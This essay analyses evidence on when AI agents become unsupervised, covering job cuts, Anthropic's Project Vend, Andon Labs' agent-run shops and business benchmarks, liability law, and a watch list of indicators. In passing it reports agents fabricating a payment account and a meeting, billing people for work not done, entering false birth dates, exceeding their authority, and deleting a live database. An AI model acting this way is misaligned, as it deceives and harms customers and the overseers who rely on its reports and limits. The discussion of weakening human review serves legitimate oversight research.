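In 2025 Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, said in a podcast interview that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because with AI agents he needed "less heads". The company explained at the time that it had stopped replacing support engineers who left and had moved hundreds of employees into sales, professional services and other work, so not all of the roughly 4,000 jobs were cut through dismissals.

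If "hundreds" means at most 900, and 15% of the original 9,000 left on their own within a year (an assumed but ordinary rate), together they account for 2,250 posts. Salesforce would have shed the other 1,750 some other way, perhaps through dismissals or by using fewer contractors. It doesn't seem to have published a breakdown.

The agent could plausibly have done this much work. Salesforce says Agentforce has resolved about 3 million help-site inquiries. That is about 750 for each of the 4,000 posts, or only three or four per working day even if they all arrived in one year. A difficult technical case can take hours, although the inquiries that an agent resolves are probably easier. Salesforce sells Agentforce, so it has more reason than most employers to credit the agent.

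Five thousand people still worked there. Benioff described a system in which people handled about half the conversations and the software passed them what it couldn't resolve. The smaller staff is decent evidence that AI agents were finishing many conversations alone, but weak evidence on whether anyone had to approve the more consequential actions, such as changing a customer's account.

### Reversals at Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

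In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologized and admitted it had been wrong to decide it didn't need the roles.

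The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls should have raised doubts. If a call takes ten minutes, that many calls take about 333 hours, which is the work of roughly nine full-time employees. Removing them would free up 45 employees only if the average call lasted about 50 minutes.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. Most of those agents would have worked for outside contractors, so their job losses would not have appeared as Klarna layoffs. In 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human.

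Klarna kept its AI assistant, though the press often reports that the company abandoned AI. Later in 2025, Klarna said the assistant did the work of 853 human agents. The company had restored a way to escalate to a person, while the assistant continued to take on more of the routine work. Judged by headcount alone, this would have looked like a retreat from automation.

### When the reviewers go

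Large job cuts can leave supervision unchanged. Suppose a support department has 90 people who answer customers and 10 who approve refunds. An agent learns to answer most questions, and the company dismisses 60 of the 90. The cut might make the news, but one of the 10 still has to approve every refund. If the company instead dismissed only the 10 approvers, hardly anyone would notice, but the agent might then be paying refunds that nobody checks.

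Cutting review, approval and escalation posts is therefore much better evidence than the size of a layoff, provided the volume and quality of work stay the same. A company that also processes half as many refunds may just need fewer approvers. If errors triple, it has removed supervision that the agent still needed and will probably have to restore it. The company also has to check a random sample for errors, because the mistakes that approvers used to catch would otherwise go unrecorded. The duty must also have ended rather than moved to a team leader, as the phone calls did at Commonwealth Bank.

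No employer appears to have both announced that it cut such posts and published error rates from before and after the cuts. Vercel and Intercom stopped requiring human review of some code, but their reviewers were engineers with other work to do. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes with a human review fell while the number of reviewers grew by half. So companies can reduce human review without laying anyone off, and the change would not appear in a layoff count.

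Employers may also be creating jobs to manage agents. TechRadar's *The AI layoffs may have finally ended* reported in September 2026 that businesses might be hiring more people just to use AI effectively, and the New York Fed's survey found that some firms were adding workers proficient with AI. Neither finding shows how many of these people supervise agents.

A company can add supervisory jobs while supervising its agents less. If five people oversee agents that handle 10,000 conversations a day, they have about 14 seconds per conversation in an eight-hour shift. They can't read them all, so they must be handling exceptions or auditing a sample. The duties in a job advertisement would help distinguish supervision, such as approving every refund above $200, from auditing, such as reviewing the refunds an agent paid last week.

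## Agents given responsibility for a whole job

Salesforce's support agent answers customers' questions, but people still decide what the support department should work on, how much it can spend and what to do when a wrong answer costs a customer money. An agent responsible for the whole workflow would choose what to do next, handle exceptions, manage a budget and be accountable for the result. At the online shop, an agent responsible for the whole checkout, rather than just for fixing a fault in it, would have to notice that sales had fallen, work out whether a fault or a price rise was the cause, pay for the remedy and compensate customers who were charged twice.

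### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and used Slack to deal with customers, who were Anthropic staff.

Claudius had human help, some of it hidden from it. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and also posed as the wholesaler. Claudius's email tool couldn't send real emails, so every order went to the people running the experiment. Anthropic, unlike Presto, disclosed this.

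The shop lost money. Claudius passed up $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It bought tungsten cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount although they were about 99% of its customers. When an employee questioned this, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

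Claudius did some individual tasks well, such as quickly finding two suppliers of Dutch products. It was much worse at keeping to a decision from one week to the next, which a person responsible for a whole job has to do. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes better results from the shop run by its AI agent, Claudius. Claudius got newer models, a web browser, customer records and a list of what it had paid for each item. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop improved while people still supervised its spending. Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay, so it had to check with a person before every purchase.

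Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects the shop became profitable in spite of Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. This is a reason for caution about letting one agent take over the supervision of another.

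People mattered most when something unusual happened. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius offered a colleague $10 an hour to guard the refrigerator, an offer that was below California's minimum wage and beyond its authority. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, and the reporters manipulated it into giving away its whole inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

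### Shops and businesses in 2026

Andon Labs has since given agents more freedom. It signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco store and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit, as Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours and hired the staff. By August the store had made sales but no profit.

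People helped decide the dismissal in Stan's title, although Andon Labs' co-founder describes such businesses as having zero human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it wrote months earlier. People at Andon Labs noticed the problem and told Luna to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways, and people at Andon Labs reviewed, approved and carried out the recommendation. Andon Labs is also the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, which protects them from Luna's mistakes.

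A Stockholm café run by Mona, another of the company's agents, has also struggled. According to an account quoted by Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that in November most days brought fewer than 10 purchases, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

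The newest trial used much stronger models. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each invented and ran five online businesses, with $1,000 for each business. All 15 lost money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
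| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Profit over three days is a poor test of whether an agent can run a business. Astra came first by doing very little, and an agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. Fable's result is more encouraging, although it lost $1,013. It turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into sales, while people typically manage about 4%. At 4%, its revenue would have been about $940 higher, nearly enough to cover the loss.

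However, these losses exclude the cost of running the models, which can be the largest expense. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), a similar 72-hour trial, the agents used about $2,800 of computing, spent $360 on everything else, and earned nothing. One billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs had to void the invoices.

An agent that asks for less help isn't always better. Faisal writes that Andon Labs' rules allowed no human help, but that Astra still filed 21 requests for it and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Neon did more of these tasks itself, and twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms.

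| Part of the job | Claudius, later version | Luna | Agents in the 15 businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to do next | Chose stock and prices | Chose stock, prices, hours and staff | Chose the business itself |
| Handling exceptions | Staff stepped in repeatedly | Andon Labs prompted and reviewed the dismissal | Astra asked for help; Neon mostly carried on |
| Managing the budget | Needed a person for each purchase | Had a corporate card | Had a bank account and debit card |
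| Answering for the result | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |

The agents' control over choices and money grew a great deal between early 2025 and late 2026. The bottom row didn't change.

### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, alongside the company's other measures of the pace of AI development.

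Leading a piece of work means directing it, not just following instructions. In ordinary coding, people still do most of the directing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People still supervised the research that Claude led, so the 26% figure does not measure unsupervised work. Readers could easily miss this in a headline such as *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

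Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and they may share Claude's blind spots about who was in charge. The rise in the share of work rated as led by Claude could also exaggerate the underlying change. Suppose the models scored each piece of work from 0 to 10 for how far Claude directed it, and counted anything above 7 as led by Claude. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average from 4.67 to 6.36 would raise the share from about 1% to about 26%. This scale is invented, but any measure with a cutoff can exaggerate a change in this way. The estimate would be much more convincing if people rated a random sample of the same work.

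A separate test supports the direction of the trend. Anthropic checked whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is real progress, because choosing the next step is the part of research that most resembles owning a project, but choosing one step is much easier than keeping a project on course for months.

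### The Remote Labor Index

Paid freelance work offers a test that doesn't depend on a company's view of its own staff. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Human judges decided whether each agent's result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice that of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

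Agents can be useful well before anyone can leave them unsupervised. Suppose a firm needs 100 projects that would cost $600 each from a freelancer. An agent attempts each one for $20, and an employee spends $60 worth of time checking each result. If 41 pass and freelancers redo the other 59, the firm pays $43,400 instead of $60,000. The saving depends on the employee, because without the check the firm would deliver 59 projects that are worse than a professional's and wouldn't know which ones.

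Even a score of 100% on the index wouldn't show that an agent could take responsibility for the work. Each project comes with a written brief and the necessary files, so a person has already decided what is worth doing and what the client wants. The test ends at delivery, and it doesn't measure other things a freelancer may have to do, such as question a bad brief, agree to a price, absorb an overrun, fix a defect the client finds later, or refund the client if the work is useless.

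### Moffatt v. Air Canada

When an agent makes a mistake, the person or company behind it is generally held legally responsible. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death when the airline's chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of getting his ticket. According to another page of the website, the airline didn't give this discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

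Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot provided. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and owed Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

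The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered questions. But the reasoning applies at least as strongly to an agent that issues refunds or signs contracts, since the company has given it more power. Other rules lead to similar results:

- The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.
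- California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or say that somebody else was at fault.
- In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a US federal judge let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which supplies screening software, on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The "agent" here was the software company, not the software.
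- The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It compensates people for injury and for damage to property or personal data, so it wouldn't help a business that had only lost money.

These rules differ on whether the vendor or the customer pays, but none of them makes the agent pay.

### Can an agent be accountable?

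Some parts of accountability could apply to an agent. It can record its decisions and give reasons for them, and its owner can restrict or replace it after a failure. But Claudius's explanations included a meeting that never took place, so the record has to come from a source other than the agent. An agent also has no money to compensate anyone with, and what it stands to lose if dismissed would not reassure a customer.

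A legislature could change this. Companies are legal persons without being human, and in 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The EU never created that status. An agent could pay claims from its own capital or compulsory insurance, but a person or firm would have to fund either one. An owner who provided too little money could keep the agent's profits and leave victims with the losses.

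For now, an "accountable agent" can only mean that a named person or firm accepts the consequences of work that nobody checked. Air Canada's liability didn't depend on whether an employee had reviewed the chatbot's answer, so liability alone doesn't show that supervision has ended. A specific grant of authority is better evidence. The online shop might let its agent issue up to $5,000 in refunds a month without approval and hold the operations manager responsible for the total. If the shop raised the limit to $50,000 after a year of audited results, it would be trusting the agent with more unsupervised work and risking its own money.

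The manager's name on the policy could still be a formality. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how people with little control over an automated system can be blamed when it fails. A manager who can't see the refunds, lower the limit or switch off the agent is in that position.

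## Which signposts come first

An online shop would probably let its agent skip permission prompts long before giving it a refund budget. If companies generally removed supervision in the same order, an early signpost would give outsiders some warning of the later ones.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists group statistics by when they change direction relative to the whole economy. *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators* explains that leading indicators generally turn before a recession begins or ends, coincident indicators at about the same time, and lagging indicators afterward. Building permits, for example, tend to fall before a recession because builders apply for them well before they start work.

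Moore and Shiskin (1967), in *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, rated 122 indicators on six criteria. They asked whether economists understand an indicator's role in the business cycle, how well the data measure it, whether it has followed past cycles, how consistent its timing has been, how smoothly it moves, and how promptly it is published. Each criterion was worth up to 100 points, and the overall score was the average. They conceded that scoring might only move the analyst's judgment to an earlier stage, where it is harder to see.

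Signposts for AI agents would score badly on past performance and timing, because nobody has observed agents complete the shift to unsupervised operation. A short record can also mislead. Unemployment among married men seemed to start rising an average of 15 months before the economy peaked, but that average came from only two peaks, with leads of 19 and 11 months. Longer records for all workers suggested about four months.

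A signpost's lead time must also be measured against a date, and for agents the most useful one is when a particular kind of action becomes unsupervised. Therefore, if approval prompts disappear but a colleague still reads every change, their disappearance is at most a leading indicator.

### Indicators and warning

From about 1948, US intelligence agencies listed the steps that the Soviet Union would probably take before going to war, so that analysts would know what to look for. This method is called indicators and warning. The agencies at first sorted the steps into long-range, intermediate and short-range preparations, but most later lists dropped these categories because they could mislead analysts. For example, some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May and waited there for more than three months.

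A list of signposts is most useful if it helps distinguish one explanation from another. Ramsey and Boerner, in *A Study in Indications Methodology*, had five experts score 28 indicators against seven kinds of hostile action, from +2 (strong evidence for) to −2 (strong evidence against). On the eight indicators they analyzed further, limited war and guerrilla war had very similar scores, so those indicators were hardly any help in distinguishing the two. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a guide for intelligence analysts, compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is sick but not with which illness. The guide recommends trying to disprove each explanation and considering how easily someone could fake the evidence.

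Suppose the shop's vendor claims that its agent now issues refunds unsupervised. With illustrative scores, the method looks like this:

| Observation | Nobody checks refunds first | Shop staff approve them each evening | The vendor's hidden workers approve them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor advertises "autonomous refunds" | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Refunds arrive within a minute, day and night | +1 | −2 | +1 |
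| The vendor's labor costs stay flat while refunds grow tenfold | +1 | +1 | −2 |

The advertisement is useless here. The fast refunds are evidence against evening approval, and the flat labor costs are evidence against hidden workers, so only the first explanation remains.

RAND found that intelligence agencies had made little effort to test whether structured techniques like these improve analysis. Choosing signposts in advance does at least make it harder to decide afterward that whatever happened was a sign of autonomy.

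### The cases side by side

| Case | What changed | Who bears a failure | Who can verify it | Easiest way to fake it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presto and Nate | Companies claimed automation | Mostly investors | Regulators, afterward | Hide the workers | No shift occurred |
| Elevators, ships and metros | Attendants left | Owners and passengers | Anyone with the payroll or duty roster | Move the attendant out of sight | Lost jobs lag |
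| Robotaxis | Safety drivers left the car | Company and road users | Riders, but only for the car itself | Watch each car remotely | Coincides, if nobody watches remotely |
| Claude Code | Automatic review became the default | Mostly users | Anyone who installs it | Keep the name but change the rules | Lags for users who already skipped prompts |
| Interruptions | People stepped in more or less often | Users | Mostly the vendor | Pay less attention | Unclear |
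| Unreviewed code | AI approved low-risk changes | Company and customers | The company, or anyone for public code | Add trivial changes | Coincides, if nobody watches the release |
| Write access | Agents could change live systems | The system's owner and customers | The owner | Grant access but require approval elsewhere | Leads |
| Fin and Devin | Vendors tied fees to results | Vendor, up to the fee or cap | Mostly the vendor | Redefine the result | Leads, weakly |
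| Insurance | Some insurers covered agents | Insurer, up to the limit | Insurer and customer | Require approval in the small print | Lags |
| Job cuts | Employers credited AI | Workers, and employers if they must rehire | State agencies, to a limited extent | Relabel an ordinary layoff | Can lead or lag |
| Whole jobs | Agents got budgets | The business's owner | The owner | Have staff quietly fix problems | Coincides, if staff stop approving |

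The earliest signposts tend to be weak because they are easy to reverse. Stronger ones can come too late to be a warning. For example, by the time a company dismisses the people who approve refunds, the agent may have been paying refunds unchecked for a year.

### Testing a proposed order

A plausible order would be:

1. Users bypass permission prompts.
2. Vendors change the default.
3. Companies stop reviewing low-risk work.
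4. Agents get standing write access to live systems.
5. Vendors and insurers accept losses from agents' mistakes.
6. Companies eliminate review posts.

Claude Code fits the first two steps well. According to Anthropic, the share of users with rules pre-approving some shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks in June 2026. The company changed the default that August. Codex users could also avoid prompts, but OpenAI continued to require approval by default before the agent leaves its sandbox, so avoiding prompts doesn't always lead to a new default.

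The third step happened out of order. Vercel and Intercom described their unreviewed merges in April, four months before Claude Code's default changed. This is possible because a company can drop prompts and code review in either order.

Write access came even earlier. Replit's agent could delete a live database in July 2025, and Amazon's Kiro reportedly had enough access to disrupt a cloud service that December. Both companies then tightened their controls. Write access might still belong fourth if the step means access that a company grants deliberately and keeps after a serious failure, but the cases so far don't show a company doing that.

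The fifth step combines several things that happened years apart. Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018, and Intercom charged for Fin by result well before Claude Code had an auto mode, but it isn't clear that either accepted losses from actions nobody had approved. Many insurers have instead sought to exclude AI from ordinary policies. They did so after companies had started using agents, so an exclusion doesn't show that customers still supervise their agents.

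Elevator operators' jobs disappeared late, as the sixth step predicts. But Commonwealth Bank announced job cuts before its voice system could replace the staff, and had to reverse them. Early cuts may show only that managers expected too much of the technology. There is no clear case yet of review jobs themselves disappearing.

Only the move from the first step to the second is well supported, and mainly by evidence from one product. The list is useful as a checklist, but it would be a poor guide to when each step will happen.

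### A different order inside AI companies

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes another order, for how agents would take over AI companies' own research. They would first execute the work, then review other agents' work, and finally decide what to research and which models to train or release. The report comes from Apollo Research, the safety company that tested Claude Code's auto mode.

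They argue that as agents take over more steps, each remaining human step slows a project by a larger factor. They cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 80 are waiting. Removing half the waiting cuts the project to 60 hours, making it 1.7 times as fast. Removing the other half cuts it to 20 hours, which triples the speed. A company in a race would find the last human checks the most tempting to remove, although they may also be the most important.

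The evidence on execution is strong, since Claude writes more than 90% of the code merged at Anthropic. The evidence on review is harder to interpret. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those, or roughly one in every one to two million of all records. But this figure appears to cover only the review of safety flags, so it would exclude engineers who watch an agent or read its code.

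Pistillo and colleagues describe decision-making as the least advanced part, with people still setting the overall direction and making the consequential decisions, which fits the order they give. In their summary, however, they treat the 26% of research that Claude "leads" as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and release decisions. This goes beyond the evidence, because Claude could lead a quarter of the research without approving any model's release.

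### Separate tracks

The signposts may not appear in a single order, because companies can remove supervision from low-stakes, reversible work while keeping it on dangerous or regulated work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends matching human oversight to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability.

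Vercel fits this view. It lets AI approve low-risk changes in its largest codebase, but in the codebase for its AI development kit, where agents wrote 25% to 40% of merged pull requests over four weeks, people still controlled every merge, according to SimpMusic. The two codebases would therefore fall on different steps of the six-step list. California's freeway ban split Waymo's service in a similar way.

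*Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) gives three reasons why agents rarely approve merges: what the infrastructure can do, what the tools offer by default, and what the organization trusts agents with. Better models might not change any of these. In the paper's data, agents were the recorded approvers of 54 merged pull requests, or 0.24%. A person had already completed the review in 33 of those cases, so at most 21 merges rested on an agent's authority alone.

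People may supervise agents less on harder work. In its February study, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of customers' agent actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Complex work isn't necessarily dangerous, but long tasks are harder to approve step by step, so companies may relax supervision for convenience even if the risk hasn't fallen.

The cases fit separate tracks for low-risk and high-stakes work better than they fit a single order. The tracks probably influence each other, because a company that has merged thousands of unreviewed documentation changes may be more willing to let agents make payments unsupervised. But the high-stakes track could stall for decades, as it did on metro lines that kept their drivers. A rise in unsupervised low-risk work is therefore weak evidence that high-stakes work will soon become unsupervised too.

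### When companies aim for the signpost

A signpost can become less informative once companies know that investors or customers judge them by it. This is an example of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

The law covers at least four mechanisms, and all of them could affect the share of code merged without human review:

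- The measure is only loosely related to the goal. Companies with the highest shares will include many that simply have easy code, much as a basketball team that picks players only by height will get some poor players.
- The relationship breaks down at extremes. A rise from 20% to 40% may reflect better agents, while a rise to 99% may mean that nobody is paying attention.
- Changing the measure doesn't change what it was supposed to show. Removing a reviewer raises the share but doesn't make the agent more reliable.
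- Companies cheat, for example by splitting one harmless change into ten.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Splitting changes to raise the share merged without review would be mostly useless, as in the weak form. If companies competed for the highest share by dropping reviews that still caught serious errors, they would make their software worse, as in the strong form. They show that the strong form is more likely when the gap between the measure and the goal is occasionally enormous. This may well be true of agents, since thousands of safe merges can precede one that exposes every customer's data.

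### Combinations that are harder to fake

Economists also combine measures. The Conference Board's *US Leading Indicators* (2025) signals a recession only if its leading index is falling at an annual rate of more than 4.1% and weakness is widespread among the index's components.

Combining signposts helps only if a company can't fake them all in the same way. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has stopped checking its agent, then sees two signposts that are each four times as likely to appear if it has stopped as if it hasn't. If the signposts are independent apart from their shared link to whether the company has stopped, together they raise the probability to 80%. If every company that shows one also shows the other, the second adds no information and the probability rises only to 50%.

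The watch list below therefore pairs measures that a company would have to manipulate in different ways. A company can raise its share of unreviewed code by adding trivial changes, but this won't help if the measure covers only payment code and an outsider checks a random sample for errors. The thresholds are judgments, and readers should set them in advance, as Vercel did with the revert rate that would have ended its trial.

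| What to watch | Threshold | Where to look | What would count against a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | Claude Code and Codex both start without human approval for business customers, and most customers keep the setting for a year | Product manuals, release notes and usage reports | A vendor restores prompts, or large customers turn them back on |
| Public code | The average unreviewed share for the same five agents rises from 48% to 65% in two consecutive samples, while a sample of the code shows no more errors | Amplifying's index and a separate audit | The share falls toward the 14% or so for human-written code |
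| Sensitive code | Three large companies stop requiring human review for payments and logins, and outside auditors find no rise in errors for a year | Engineering posts and audit reports | A company restores human review after an incident |
| Write access | Two companies leave an agent's access unchanged after a failure costing them over $1 million, without adding human approval | Incident reports and financial filings | The company adds an approver or withdraws access |
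| Robotaxis | A fleet of over 1,000 cars has no employees on board, and remote staff help on fewer than one ride in 100 | Regulators' inspections | Monitors return to the cars, or remote staff grow as fast as the fleet |
| Payment by result | A vendor pays for customers' losses from unapproved actions, and its labor costs grow much more slowly than its volume | Contracts and audited accounts | The vendor starts counting human-assisted work as a success |
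| Insurance | An insurer pays a claim of over $1 million for an unapproved action and renews at the same limit | Policy wording and insurers' announcements | The renewal requires human approval |
| Review posts | Five large employers halve their approval posts while volume holds steady and audited errors don't rise for a year | Layoff notices, job advertisements and audits | Employers rehire approvers or give the duty to team leaders |
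| AI companies' research | A company lets an agent approve a major training run or a release with no human sign-off | Safety reports and government disclosures | People still make the final decision |

The 17-point rise required for public code is well above the margin of error between Amplifying's samples. Keeping the same five agents leaves out newcomers such as ZCode.

Outsiders can already check the default settings and some of the public code, but most of the other signposts depend on figures that companies don't regularly publish. Pistillo and colleagues want CAISI, the US government's AI standards center, to set a minimum reporting standard, because each AI company currently chooses what to measure and when to publish it. A standard would make companies easier to compare, but it would give them a fixed target, so auditors would need to vary which actions they sample.

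Even in public code, agents' work can go undisclosed. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined 349,156 GitHub pull requests that changed infrastructure code, the files that tell software how to set up servers and other systems. Disclosed agents wrote 3.1% of them and undisclosed agents wrote 8.0%. Anyone counting only the disclosed agents would miss about 72% of the agents' pull requests, and could mistake better labeling for a surge in agent use.
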